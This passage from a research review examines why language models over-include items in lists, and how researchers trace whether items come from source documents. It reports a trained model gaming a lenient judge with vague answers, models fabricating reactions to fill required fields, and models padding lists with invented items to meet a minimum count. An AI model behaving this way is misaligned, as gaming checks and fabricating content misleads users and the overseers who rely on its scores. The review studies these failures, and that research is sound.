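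Replacing the text match with a judge did not entirely remove the problem. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also used a language model to judge during training whether a listed item matched the key. When they simplified the judge's instructions, the trained model learned to write vague or grouped answers that the judge accepted. Its score for ranking the correct answer highly fell from 48.7% to 26.2% under the judge's normal instructions. In the falls case, a weak judge might accept "various neurological conditions" as a match for "poor balance".

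### A penalty for length

The researchers then tried to stop the long lists by multiplying the reward by

max(0, 1 − λ(L − 1))

where L is the number of items and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.3, a list of one keeps its full reward, a list of two keeps 70%, a list of three 40% and a list of four 10%. A list of five or more earns nothing, even if it contains the correct answer.

The penalty shortened lists to an average of 1.2 to 1.4 items in all four models that received it. It also made the models miss far more of the correct answers.

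| Model | Correct answer in the list, no penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| m1 7B | 66.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 26.7% |
| AlphaMed 7B | 57.3% | 33.6% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 57.0% | 26.9% |

The reward formula explains why the lists became so short. If the first choice has probability p₁ of being correct and the second has probability p₂, a list of one earns p₁ on average and a list of two earns 0.7(p₁ + p₂). The longer list earns more on average only if p₂ is more than about 43% of p₁. For example, if the first choice is 40% likely to be correct, the second would have to be at least 17% likely.

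A milder penalty had a similar effect. For Qwen2.5 7B under the reward for position, a penalty of λ = 0.1 shortened the average list from 4.7 items to 1.5, and the share of lists with the correct answer fell from 55.0% to 36.0%. But the model's accuracy on questions that asked for a single answer rose from 34.6% to 47.2%, so training against long lists may also have discouraged hedging elsewhere.

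These penalties subtract for every item beyond the first, whether it is right or wrong. That suits a question with one correct answer but would work poorly for the nurse's question, because at λ = 0.3 the complete and correct list of five risk factors would earn zero. Penalizing only wrong items would avoid this, but it requires an answer key that lists every correct item.

The experiments show that rewards can change list length, but the models tested had 3 to 7 billion parameters and were given no documents. The researchers note that larger models might respond less to such penalties. A model given a guideline also has better evidence about where the list should end.

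### Agents that search the web

If training has taught commercial systems to favor long lists, the habit should show up in their results. Gupta and colleagues tested ten systems on the 900 questions of their web research benchmark, whose keys hold either one answer or a set. They sort every response into one of four categories:

- fully correct, if the list is the same as the key
- fully incorrect, if it has no correct item
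- partially correct, if it has some of the correct items but not all of them, with or without wrong ones
- correct with extraneous answers, if it has every correct item and at least one wrong one

They describe the last category as hedging. For example, a system asked who won the 1994 World Cup answers "Brazil and Italy", naming both the winner and the losing finalist. When asked for the planets, it adds Pluto to the correct eight.

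The raw share of responses with extraneous answers is a poor measure of how often a system over-lists, because a response falls into this category only if it also contains every correct item. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest share, at 1.9%, but it found every correct item in only 14.7% of its responses. The final column below therefore divides the responses with extraneous answers by all responses that contained every correct item. That column and the share of partially correct responses are calculated from the published figures.

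| System | Fully correct | Partially correct | Correct with extraneous answers | Extras among complete lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 14.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| o4 Mini Deep Research | 40.4% | 27.7% | 7.8% | 16.2% |
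| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9% | 22.9% | 5.9% | 18.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0% | 21.2% | 4.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 16.8% | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8% | 14.3% | 1.9% | 12.9% |

Of the answers that included every correct item, between 10% and 21% also included wrong ones, depending on the system. Stronger systems were not clearly better or worse on this measure. The rate was lowest for GPT-5 and highest for o3 Deep Research, and it was slightly lower for the weakest system in the table than for the strongest. Some of the variation is noise, especially for the weaker systems, which produced few complete lists. All ten systems date from 2025, so current models may do better.

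The benchmark ranks systems by F1, which Gupta and colleagues say strictly penalizes a system that lists many guesses to raise its recall. The cut-off derived above suggests that the penalty is strict only for strong systems. The Gemini agent has an average F1 of 81.9%, so it would gain from listing any item with more than roughly a 41% chance of being correct. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, with an F1 of 22.2%, the cut-off would be about 11%. The benchmark scores questions with a single answer by exact match instead. If only one country is correct, answering "Brazil and Italy" scores zero, although the ordinary F1 formula would give it 0.67.

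If these systems had learned to maximize F1, the weak ones should have added more extra items than the strong ones, but they did not do so consistently. This is mild evidence that F1 did not shape their lists, though complete lists come mostly from the easier questions, where even a weak system may have been confident.

Calling the extra items "hedging" also assumes a reason for them that can't be determined from the final list, which is all the benchmark scores. In one of the benchmark's own examples, the question asked which botanists with papers in a certain library section had never been Sherardian Professor of Botany. GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but did not remove those who had held the post, which looks more like a missed condition than hedging. Those names are background mentions in this report's terms, and a model could include them without any tendency to favor long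 lists.

Every system in the table gave more partially correct responses than complete lists with extras, which is a more serious problem for the view. A system trained to favor recall above all else should seldom leave items out. However, Gupta and colleagues attribute some of the partially correct responses to agents that ended the search too early, and a system cannot list items it never found.

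### Newer agents with longer lists

In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether research agents can find the papers that experts consider essential to a field. They gave each agent the topics of 72 widely cited surveys of research on language models and asked it to collect the relevant papers for each. The answer key was the list of papers that the survey cites, 53 on average. They first tested seven agents in late 2025, the best of which was o3, and later tested three newer ones.

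| Agent | Papers listed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 35.4 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.4 | 23.8% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171.0 | 25.1% | 8.0% | 12.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the newer agents raise recall mainly by listing more papers. Only two of the three had higher recall than o3, and the gains were small for the added length. GPT-5.6-sol listed 59 more papers per survey than o3 and found about 1.5 more of the papers in the key, so about 2.5% of the additional papers were correct. With o3's F1 at 24.4%, an added paper would need about a 12% chance of being correct to raise F1, so the longer lists make sense only if the agents are scored on recall.

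A comparison between two agents from the same company shows an improvement in search, not just longer lists. The older Qwen agent listed 42.8 papers, with 4.4% recall and 7.8% precision. Qwen3.8-Max listed four times as many at about the same precision, and its recall was nearly six times as high, so it found about 13 of the 53 papers instead of 2. If it had only padded its lists, its precision would have fallen.

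The two rounds had different conditions, which weakens all of these comparisons. The newer agents received a neutral description of the topic instead of the survey's title, and were told not to copy existing surveys. They also ran through APIs, while the older ones ran in the companies' own products. The older Qwen agent could list only papers available as preprints. A paper can also be relevant to a topic even if the survey does not cite it, so the true precision of the long lists is probably higher than the table shows.

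The results fit a preference for recall, but they don't show where it came from. Developers may have rewarded thorough research reports in training. Newer agents may also simply run more searches and report more of what they find. In 2025, the best agent listed fewer papers than the experts cited, so some lengthening was reasonable.

### Stronger models

Qian found that the stronger model did not write fewer extra items on cyberattack reports, which suggests that weak ability is not the only cause of long lists. GPT-6.1-Sol did no better than the two cheaper models on software vulnerabilities. For attacker groups, its average F1 per report was 0.684, statistically indistinguishable from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 0.675. All three models had the same prompt and narrow answer key, which may have limited the stronger model as much as the others.

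In the experiment with minimum counts, larger models did not always add more entries. Among the Qwen3.5 models that Barali and Paudel tested, showing a minimum added 0.62 entries to the lists of the 9-billion-parameter model and 1.24 to those of the 27-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek V3.2, which they ran on a commercial service, added 2.39, the most of any model. More capable models may be better at complying with a bad request. But Olmo 3.1 32B, the largest of the eight models in the main experiment, added fewer entries than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

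Usman compared how three Claude models described people's reactions to social media posts without seeing any replies. The comparison shows how much models from one company can differ.

| Model | Fabrication in prose | With required fields |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 13% |

Haiku, the smallest of the three models, refused to fill in the required fields in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not do so honestly. Sonnet, a larger and newer model, usually invented a reaction.

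Usman concludes that resistance to fabrication comes from training choices, not model size. He suggests that models learn in training to treat a schema as a hard constraint and abstention as a softer preference, so they usually follow the schema when the two conflict, unless their training has covered that conflict. His results rule out a simple improvement with size, but they cannot confirm the role of training because he compared finished products without knowing how Anthropic trained them.

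When the same three models were asked to report what a customer had said in a phone call that nobody had transcribed, none of them invented an answer in any format. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, and Opus returned JSON of its own design with the status "insufficient_data". When a transcript was available, all three filled in every field correctly. Sonnet's fabrication rate fell from 90% in the earlier setting to zero in this one, perhaps because inventing a customer's words is more obviously wrong than guessing the mood of a crowd. A general reward for complete output would not easily explain this difference, so any effect of training must depend on the kind of task.

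### More reasoning

Letting models reason before they answer did not reduce padding in Barali and Paudel's tests, even though it should give them a chance to count the correct items. With a minimum shown in the schema, Qwen3.5-9B wrote over-long lists 43% to 47% of the time without reasoning and 81% to 83% with it. Kimi K3's lists also grew longer under the minimum with reasoning on, though by less, and that comparison also changed how randomly the model chose its words. Gemma 4 31B's lists showed no clear change in length, though the share that were over-long rose from 61.8% to 66.1%.

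In 88% to 89% of the cases where Qwen3.5-9B padded the list, a phrase search of its reasoning found a mention that the document had too few items. Failure to count cannot explain those lists. Meeting the minimum took priority over listing only true items, and a plausible cause is that training rewarded following instructions. A phrase search is crude, however, and can misclassify some passages.

Barali and Paudel connect the result to AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason lowered their abstention rate by 24% on average. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, because such training usually rewards correct final answers, and a model that declines to answer cannot get that reward.

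Telling a model to reason first can lengthen or shorten its lists. In the medical experiments, this instruction raised Qwen2.5 7B's average from 2.4 items to 186. But it cut the average from 142 items to 1.5 in the version that Taveekitworachai and colleagues had trained on worked multiple-choice answers. Those answers included reasoning, so the instruction may have returned the model to a format in which it had learned to stop.

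Repeated attempts are another way to use more computation on a question. Gupta and colleagues report that the Gemini agent's share of fully correct answers rose from 67.2% with one attempt to 85.7% with eight. Many of its errors therefore vary between attempts, and it can often produce the exact list. But if 85.7% is the share of questions for which at least one of the eight lists was correct, a user would still need a way to identify the correct list.

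## The case that the answer key is too short

Every measure of over-inclusion compares a list with an answer key, and annotators sometimes leave correct items out of the key. Suppose the falls guideline names a sixth risk factor, urinary incontinence, in a table near the end, and the annotators overlook it. A model that lists all six factors has a precision of 5/6 because incontinence counts as extra, while a model that misses the table and lists only the other five gets a perfect score.

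A key can also follow a narrower rule than the question. For example, a guideline might list five risk factors for falling and separately tell staff to reassess a patient's risk after a stay in intensive care. If the question asks for the guideline's risk factors, an answer could reasonably include intensive care or leave it out. If the annotators count only the five listed factors but the prompt doesn't state this rule, a model that adds intensive care has a precision of 5/6. If they had chosen the broader rule, a model that left it out would have had a recall of 5/6.

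The annotators can correct the omission by adding incontinence to the key. The guideline doesn't settle whether intensive care belongs there, so someone has to decide where the set ends and state the limit in the prompt. If both faults are common, many items that researchers count as extra are correct, and models over-include much less than their scores suggest.

### Early evidence from GPT-4

Han, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of this argument in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*. They sorted GPT-4's errors on four extraction tasks into seven types. One type covers text that the model listed but the annotators had not marked, and another covers text that does not appear in the input.

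| What the model had to extract | Not marked by annotators, share of all errors | Absent from the input, share of all errors | Not marked, share of wrongly listed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features and opinions of them | 48.5% | 1.6% | 71% |
| Names of people, places and organizations | 11.7% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Relations between named things | 33.9% | 4.3% | 81% |
| Words that signal an event | 38.7% | 0% | 81% |

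The last column, calculated from the published counts, leaves out the errors that Han and colleagues class as misses. They write that the large number of unmarked items raises concerns about annotation quality, but they did not report how many of those items were correct. Anticoagulants would fall into the same class, because they are in the guideline and the annotators had good reason not to mark them. The figures are therefore an upper limit on the errors that entries missing from the answer key can explain.

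GPT-4 also lost points over the exact wording of an item, for example by listing "The University of Michigan" when the key had "University of Michigan". Han and colleagues tried a looser rule, which accepts an item if it is similar enough to a key entry and one contains the other. This raised F1 by 2 to 16.5 points, depending on the task. But the rule also accepts "Western Australia" for "Australia", so some of the gain may come from counting real errors as correct.

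### Expert reviews of the disagreements

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later studies have done the missing check. *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention* compared a model's labels for text messages with those of trained students. A domain expert reviewed the disagreements in the test set and found the students wrong in 39% of them, the model wrong in 55%, and both wrong in 6%. These disagreements include labels the model missed as well as labels it added.

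*Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* looked only at the model's 134 false positives. The researchers confirmed 38 as the model's errors and sent the other 96 to a radiologist, who reviewed the patients' scans. In 32 of those 96, the model had reasoned correctly, and the apparent error came from limits of the study, such as duplicates.

Some omissions from the answer key are plain oversights. In *Cross- & multi-lingual medication detection*, a model lost points for listing Rivotril and paroxetine, two medications that the annotators had not marked. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* reports that 35 of a model's apparent false positives at one hospital system turned out to be human errors. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025), experts confirmed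 that several apparent errors were correct items that the key had omitted or mislabeled.

These reviews could overstate the problem, since an expert who sees the model's answer may lean toward it. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* found that one human annotator omitted more symptoms and signs per note than GPT-5.2 did. A key based on that annotator alone would have been too short. But GPT-5.2 also wrongly added more symptoms and signs than either human did.

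### Unclear boundaries

In the study of care-home residents, a model made 21 false positives at another hospital system. Six were patients in retirement or independent-living facilities for older people, and two were in group recovery homes or facilities for substance abuse. Whether these places count as long-term care depends on how the term is defined, as with intensive care in the falls case. Three other patients had only been recommended to move into rehabilitation or assisted living later, and no sensible definition would count them as residents.

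People disagree about such boundaries too. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two trained reviewers independently extracted facts from each article, and an expert settled their differences. When the researchers audited the data-sharing labels, they corrected roughly a third of them. They attribute this to disagreement over what counts as sharing data, not to oversight.

Barali and Paudel measured how much written rules help. In an early round, they counted the items in documents using one-line definitions, and their counts matched the key on 72.5% and 65% of the documents. They then added the missing rules to five of the definitions, and agreement rose to 87.5% and 95% in the blind check described earlier, which used mostly new documents. If the people who designed the task miss the intended count about a third of the time without the full rules, a model given a one-line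 description will sometimes miss it too.

### Keys that are only a sample

Some benchmarks use an answer key that nobody intended to be complete. For literature search, the key is usually a paper's own reference list. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) tested this key on 250 computer science papers. Only 16.8% of the top 20 works that its most precise search method proposed for each paper were in that paper's reference list.

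A language model then graded how relevant each work was to the paper, using the paper's full text and the work's title and abstract. It rated 51% of the human citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the works in lists of the same length from the two best search methods. Many proposals that count as wrong against the reference list therefore seem to be relevant.

Human authors were also about 2.5 times as likely as the best methods to cite their own work or a direct collaborator's. This explains little of the gap, because such citations made up only 5% of the human lists and were no less relevant than the rest.

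The comparison favors the search methods, which ranked works by the same texts that the judge read. Researchers also have good reasons to cite a software package or a standard training algorithm whose abstract has nothing to do with their topic. And Sahu and colleagues relied on a single judge, which they did not check against human ratings. But the result still shows that the works researchers cite differ from the works that are relevant. An answer key built from citations will therefore make a good list of relevant works look over-inclusive, as probably happened to the research agents in *TaxoBench*.

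*QO-Bench* has a similar gap in its key. To build the key, the researchers started with 16,414 corporate events from a commercial feed, checked 1,376 of them against news articles and kept the 614 that three language models all confirmed. The one system that over-listed had extracted 3,465 events from the same articles into its database. Its typical list was 1.75 times as long as the key, and its precision was 28.4%. For one question about 2013, the key has two firms, and the system added a third, Trimble, which did announce and complete acquisitions that year.

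The researchers call such items "unjudged, not wrong", so they use recall as their main measure. But they do not report how many of the extra events are real, and some probably are not. In one case they traced, the system extracted five records of the same acquisition, and four had the date of the news article instead of the date of the deal. The precision of 28.4% is a lower bound, and the true value could be slightly or much higher.

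A complete answer key is almost impossible to write for an open-ended question. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) asks models for the limitations that a research paper does not acknowledge. Its key contains 1,905 limitations of 414 papers, all taken from peer reviews or later papers, so it omits any valid limitation that those sources had not raised.

### Errors by automatic judges

Even with a complete key, correct items count as errors if the program that compares the list with the key rejects them. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its benchmark asks models to write down everything they know about a subject, and a language model then judges whether passages from Wikipedia and the web support each statement. The paper tested this judge on the benchmark's own reference facts, which a different model had extracted from those same sources.

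| Facts given to the judge | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| From Wikipedia | 7,479 | 91.5% |
| From Wikipedia and the web | 45,312 | 64.1% |
| From Wikipedia, with a false detail swapped in | 3,065 | 2.2% |

The judge rejected 8.5% of the Wikipedia facts and more than a third of all the reference facts. Some of those rejections were right, because the web facts included noisy and off-topic ones. Many others happened because the judge was given only the ten top-ranked passages from a search, and the supporting passage was not among them. The judge agreed with people on 80% of a sample of 200 judgments.

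These rates allow a rough estimate of the damage. If a share p of a model's statements is correct, and the judge behaves as it did on the Wikipedia facts, the measured precision is

0.915p + 0.022(1 − p)

A model that is right 90% of the time would appear to be wrong 17% of the time instead of 10%. The real effect could be smaller, because the false facts in the test used details from unrelated subjects, and a judge may accept more of the plausible errors that models make.

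Judges can also err by accepting wrong items. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model judged whether generated medical notes revealed a sensitive diagnosis. A person who labeled 300 of the notes found that 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts were wrong, but none of its negative ones. Most of the errors came from treating symptoms as proof of a diagnosis. The same model had also labeled the ground truth, and a manual review reversed 118 of the 186 labels that rested only on symptoms. An answer key made this way is too long, so it understates over-inclusion.

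### The reply from a checked key

The best evidence against blaming the key comes from Barali and Paudel's experiment on minimum counts. They cleaned the keys under written rules before testing any model. Both later labeled 400 listed entries without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. Only five were correct items missing from the key. Their software had classed 266 of the 400 as extra, so at most about 2% of the extra entries in the sample were correct. Yet 34.5% of the models' lists were still too long when the request gave no count. Adding the five items to the key barely changed the results.

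Cleaning the answer keys did not generally make them longer. The number of correct items stayed the same for 423 of the 558 documents, rose for 59 and fell for 76, so the original annotators had included too many items slightly more often than too few.

The check detects omissions much better than unclear boundaries, because Barali and Paudel labeled the entries under their own counting rules. An entry that is correct under a broader reading would still count as extra. Their key for skills in job advertisements was the least certain. Even under the final rules, one of them matched its counts on only two of five documents and the other on three. But no plausible reading makes "Thanks, Alan" a request or "GRAND TOTAL" an item on a receipt. In *HUGO-CS*, too, many of the extra experiments came from ignoring an instruction, so a longer key would not make them correct.

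### How much the key can explain

Let P be the measured precision and q the share of the extra items that are really correct. The corrected precision is

P + q(1 − P)

Estimates of q vary with how people made the key. For the keys that Barali and Paudel checked, q is at most about 0.02. For ordinary keys, a value near 0.2 is plausible, since Qian attributed 19.9% of the errors to items missing from the key and the study of biomedical concepts found 17.3%. The review of text messages suggests that q could reach 0.4 where annotators work quickly through a large dataset.

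If the measured precision is 0.3, counting the extra items that are actually correct raises it to 0.44 if 20% of them are correct and to 0.58 if 40% are. To reach 0.9, about 86% would have to be correct. Short keys therefore explain a minority of over-inclusion where annotators tried to list every correct item. They may explain most of it where the key is only a sample, as in literature search, but such a benchmark cannot be used to measure how much a model over-includes.

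In the nurse's list, a better key would not make any of the three extra items correct.

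## How to tell whether an item came from the documents or from the model

A text search can show that the guideline mentions anticoagulants, but not whether that mention led the model to list them. To find out, researchers change the model's input or examine its internal computations.

### Searching the text

A text search of the source document catches invented items well. Barali and Paudel hand-labeled 99 list entries as invented, and the search found none of them in the source document, even when it allowed small differences in wording.

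The search often misses items that the model reworded. In the meeting transcripts, where each answer was a one-sentence summary, only 7.5% of the extra entries passed. In Qian's example, a model listed "Spearphishing Link", the standard name for an attack technique, where the report described a malicious hyperlink in an email. Formatting can also hide a match. In a trial on 30 reports, Qian's software found supporting evidence for only 4.6% of the items when line breaks in the PDFs split sentences, and for 22% after Qian fixed this.

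The result also depends on which text the software searches. In *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), models read malicious scripts and list traces of an attack. Items echoed from the prompt made up 53% of the false positives from one Qwen coding model but about 8% from a larger one. If the hospital's system prompt used "high cholesterol" to show how an entry should look, searching only the guideline would make that item look as if the model had invented it.

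### Asking without the documents

A tester can find out what a model can supply from memory by removing the guideline and asking the question several times. If the model names Parkinson's disease in 18 of 20 attempts, it does not need the guideline to produce that item. But it would probably name muscle weakness, which is in the guideline, about as often. The test therefore identifies items that could have come from memory, including many that the model may have read in the guideline.

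If the model never names an item without the guideline, that doesn't prove the item came from the guideline either. A paragraph about unsteady walking might lead the model to list Parkinson's disease even though the paragraph doesn't mention it. Some models also decline to answer without documents, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did on every question in the Google study of insufficient context, and a refusal reveals little about what a model learned in training.

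Asking the model why it listed an item is quicker but less reliable. In *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of hacker groups, GPT-4 extracted attack techniques from a report on the group Lyceum. The researchers had removed a table listing eight techniques, and GPT-4 returned eleven. When they asked about one of them, its answer was that the report did not specifically mention the technique, and it justified the inclusion by what malware often does. This suggests that the technique came from the model's general knowledge, but GPT-4 generated the explanation after the list, so it may not describe how the item got there.

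### Comparing probabilities

Software can also measure how likely an item was with and without the documents. It keeps the question and the written answer fixed, removes the documents, and recomputes the item's log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of its probability. A log-probability of zero means the item was certain, and lower values mean it was less likely. The figures below are illustrative.

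| Item | With the guideline | Without it | Difference | Times more likely with the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | −2.0 | −2.3 | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| Anticoagulant medication | −2.0 | −9.0 | 7.0 | about 1,100 |

The model gives Parkinson's disease and anticoagulants a probability of 13.5% each with the guideline. Without it, the probability of Parkinson's disease falls only to 10%, so that item depends little on the documents. The probability of anticoagulants falls to about 0.01%, so that item depends on the documents.

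The difference measures how much an item depends on the documents, not whether the item is correct. "Anticoagulants" depends heavily on the guideline but is still an extra item. "Muscle weakness" is a correct answer, but it might show as small a difference as "Parkinson's disease" because the model learned in training that muscle weakness causes falls.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested how well this difference identifies unsupported sentences. For each sentence, the detector computes

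gap = average over tokens of (log-probability with documents − log-probability without)

and flags sentences with a small gap. Bouke used three sets of answers that already had labels for unsupported content:

- RAGTruth, with 600 sampled responses that summarize documents, describe data or answer questions
- TofuEval, with 884 summaries of meetings
- RAGBench, with 598 short answers to questions

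The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap with passage removal, fluency and length | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite (2024) | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
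| MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The gap is informative but often wrong, and a language model that reads the documents and judges each sentence does better on all three sets. The main advantage of the gap is that it needs less computation. With a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, it reached 0.717 on RAGTruth using about one forty-seventh of what the judge used.

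The detector did worst on RAGBench, where models can often answer from memory. When they can, even a supported answer has a small gap, so the detector misclassifies it as unsupported. Questions about falls would probably have the same problem, because models have learned so much about falls.

Measuring the gap for each sentence separately helped. When Bouke instead gave every sentence the average gap of its whole answer, the AUC on RAGTruth fell from 0.745 to 0.690. Averaging would also make a list with seven items from the guideline and one from memory look well supported.

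None of the six models that computed the probabilities had written the answers. A hospital can therefore use this method to check a commercial model whose probabilities it cannot see. But the gap then measures how much the scoring model relies on the guideline, and the model that wrote the list may contain more or less information about falls.

### Removing passages

Removing all the documents at once does not show which passage mattered, so Bouke also split each set of documents into five chunks, removed them one at a time, and recorded which chunk's removal lowered a sentence's probability most. For 120 supported sentences, three annotators judged that the recorded chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%.

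Removing one passage at a time fails when two passages contain the same information. Suppose passages A and B both mention anticoagulants, and the item's log-probability is −1 if at least one of them is present and −7 if both are missing. Removing only A or only B leaves the log-probability at −1, so the item appears not to depend on any passage.

ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes random subsets of the passages instead and fits a linear model that gives each passage its own effect. In the example, the log-probability averages −1 over the subsets with A and −4 over those without it, so A gets an effect of 3, as does B. The fit finds the dependence that single removals miss, but it assumes that the two effects add up, so it predicts −5.5 instead of −7 when both passages are missing.

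Removing text also shortens the prompt, shifts the remaining tokens, and can take away the topic along with the fact. For example, removing a paragraph on unsteady walking might make the model less likely to list Parkinson's disease, even if the paragraph never mentions the disease.

### Replacing the facts

If a document contains facts that the model cannot have learned, a correct answer must come from the document. In *PRGB Benchmark*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had language models write documents with a placeholder where each answer belonged. They then filled the placeholder with different values of the same type and asked the question again for each value. The benchmark has 3,887 questions in English and 3,387 in Chinese. Some of the questions require several values.

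A tester can change a fact in the document rather than ask about obscure facts, because newer models learn facts that older ones did not know. In the falls guideline, for example, the tester could replace "sedative medication" with "antifungal medication". A model that then lists antifungals has used the guideline, and one that still lists sedatives has probably used its memory.

The method measures a model's general behavior, but it cannot show the source of an item in a list that the model has already written from the real guideline. Changing the guideline may also alter the behavior that the tester wants to measure. For example, a model might rely less than usual on a guideline that lists antifungals as a cause of falls, because the claim is implausible.

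A tester can instead keep the names and change the document's claims about them. When Qian added a sentence to each report retracting the true vulnerability, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stopped listing that vulnerability in 34.1% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 76.2%. Items that disappear after such an edit must depend on the text. Those that remain could come from the model's memory or from the rest of the report, which still named the vulnerability.

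### Reading the model's internal activity

The tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its internal values can also examine which parts of the computation raised an item's probability. Earlier work mostly compared the feed-forward layers, treated as a sign of memory, with attention to the documents. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each token's probability among seven sources: the question, the documents, the answer so far, the latest token, that token's initial representation, the feed-forward layers, and a final step that rescales the model's internal values.

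After each part of each layer, the method converts the model's running total into a probability for the token the model wrote. The change in this probability is that part's contribution. The method then divides attention's contribution among the question, the documents and the answer so far, mainly in proportion to the attention weights. The seven contributions add up exactly to the token's final probability.

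A large contribution from the feed-forward layers is normal for a word such as "of" but suspicious for a name. Lu and colleagues therefore average each source's contribution separately for each of 18 parts of speech, which gives 126 numbers per response. They train a classifier on these numbers to detect responses with unsupported content. The F1 scores below measure how well it classifies whole responses, not lists of items. The second dataset, Dolly, has answers from only three of the models.

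| Model that wrote the responses | RAGTruth F1 | RAGTruth AUC | Dolly F1 | Dolly AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.82 | – | – |

These AUCs are not comparable with Bouke's, which mostly rank single sentences.

The classifier works reasonably well, but its signals do not directly show whether a response came from the model's memory or the documents. A large contribution from the final rescaling step to numbers suggests an unsupported response in Llama 2 7B but a supported one in Llama 2 13B, so each model needs its own classifier. The method also requires full access to the model and takes about 20 seconds per response. The hospital could learn from it only that something in the nurse's list was unsupported.

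### The answer written so far

Internal activity suggests that items can also come from the text the model has already written, not only from the documents or the model's memory. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, found that unsupported fragments of an answer depend more on this earlier text, and less on the documents, than supported fragments do.

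One method starts from a token in the answer and works backward through the layers, dividing the token's score among the inputs that produced it. It then combines the scores of the meaningful words in each text fragment. In a check on 100 samples, blocking the fragments with the highest scores affected the output most.

In one example, a model said that sesame milk is made by grinding the seeds and mixing them with water, and cited passage 2. The passages did not directly give this method, and the analysis traced the statement mainly to passages 1 and 3 and to the model's own earlier text. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treated a factual claim like a linking word such as "which", whose choice depends mostly on the words just before it.

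The examples of this pattern are individual answers, so it is unclear how general the pattern is. A detector built on these connections reached F1 scores of 77% and 82% on RAGTruth responses from two Llama models. But the detector also uses the text of the fragments, so these scores do not show how much the pattern contributes.

The idea fits Yan and Jia's finding that earlier answers in a list raise the scores of other answers of the same kind. Even if the earlier text doesn't contain the extra item, it can make the model more likely to pick that item from the guideline or from its training.

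This complicates the comparison of probabilities, because removing the guideline leaves the earlier items in place. In the illustrative example, Parkinson's disease had a log-probability of −2.3 without the guideline. If the five risk factors before it were also removed, its log-probability might fall to −5. That drop would mean the earlier items had made Parkinson's disease more likely. Since those items came from the guideline, the guideline would have had an indirect effect that the test missed.

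### Why published shares differ

Published estimates of the share of wrong items that lack support range from about 1% to 100%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

| Items counted | Unsupported |
|---|---|
| Items extracted from cyberattack reports, weighted sample | 1.2% |
| The same sample, unweighted | 10.3% |
| Extra entries from short documents, with a minimum shown | 29.5% |
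| The same entries, corrected with human labels | 23.4% |
| All entries from short documents, including correct ones | 7.0% |
| Definite claims about replies that the model could not see | 100% |

Differences between the tasks explain much of the range. The long reports that Qian used are full of names to copy, whereas a model asked for too many items from the short documents that Barali and Paudel used can run out of plausible text. The inputs in Usman's test had nothing to copy, so the 100% does not measure how often models invent things.

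The 7.0% figure is the share of inventions among all entries, including correct ones, across every model and prompt. Excluding correct entries and fragments of correct entries raises that share to about 16%, calculated from the published counts.

The 29.5% also depends heavily on how one small model pads its lists. Based on the published averages, Qwen3.5-2B alone wrote about 40% of the extra entries when the prompt showed a minimum. For the models that Barali and Paudel ran on commercial services, only 5.6% of the extra entries were invented.

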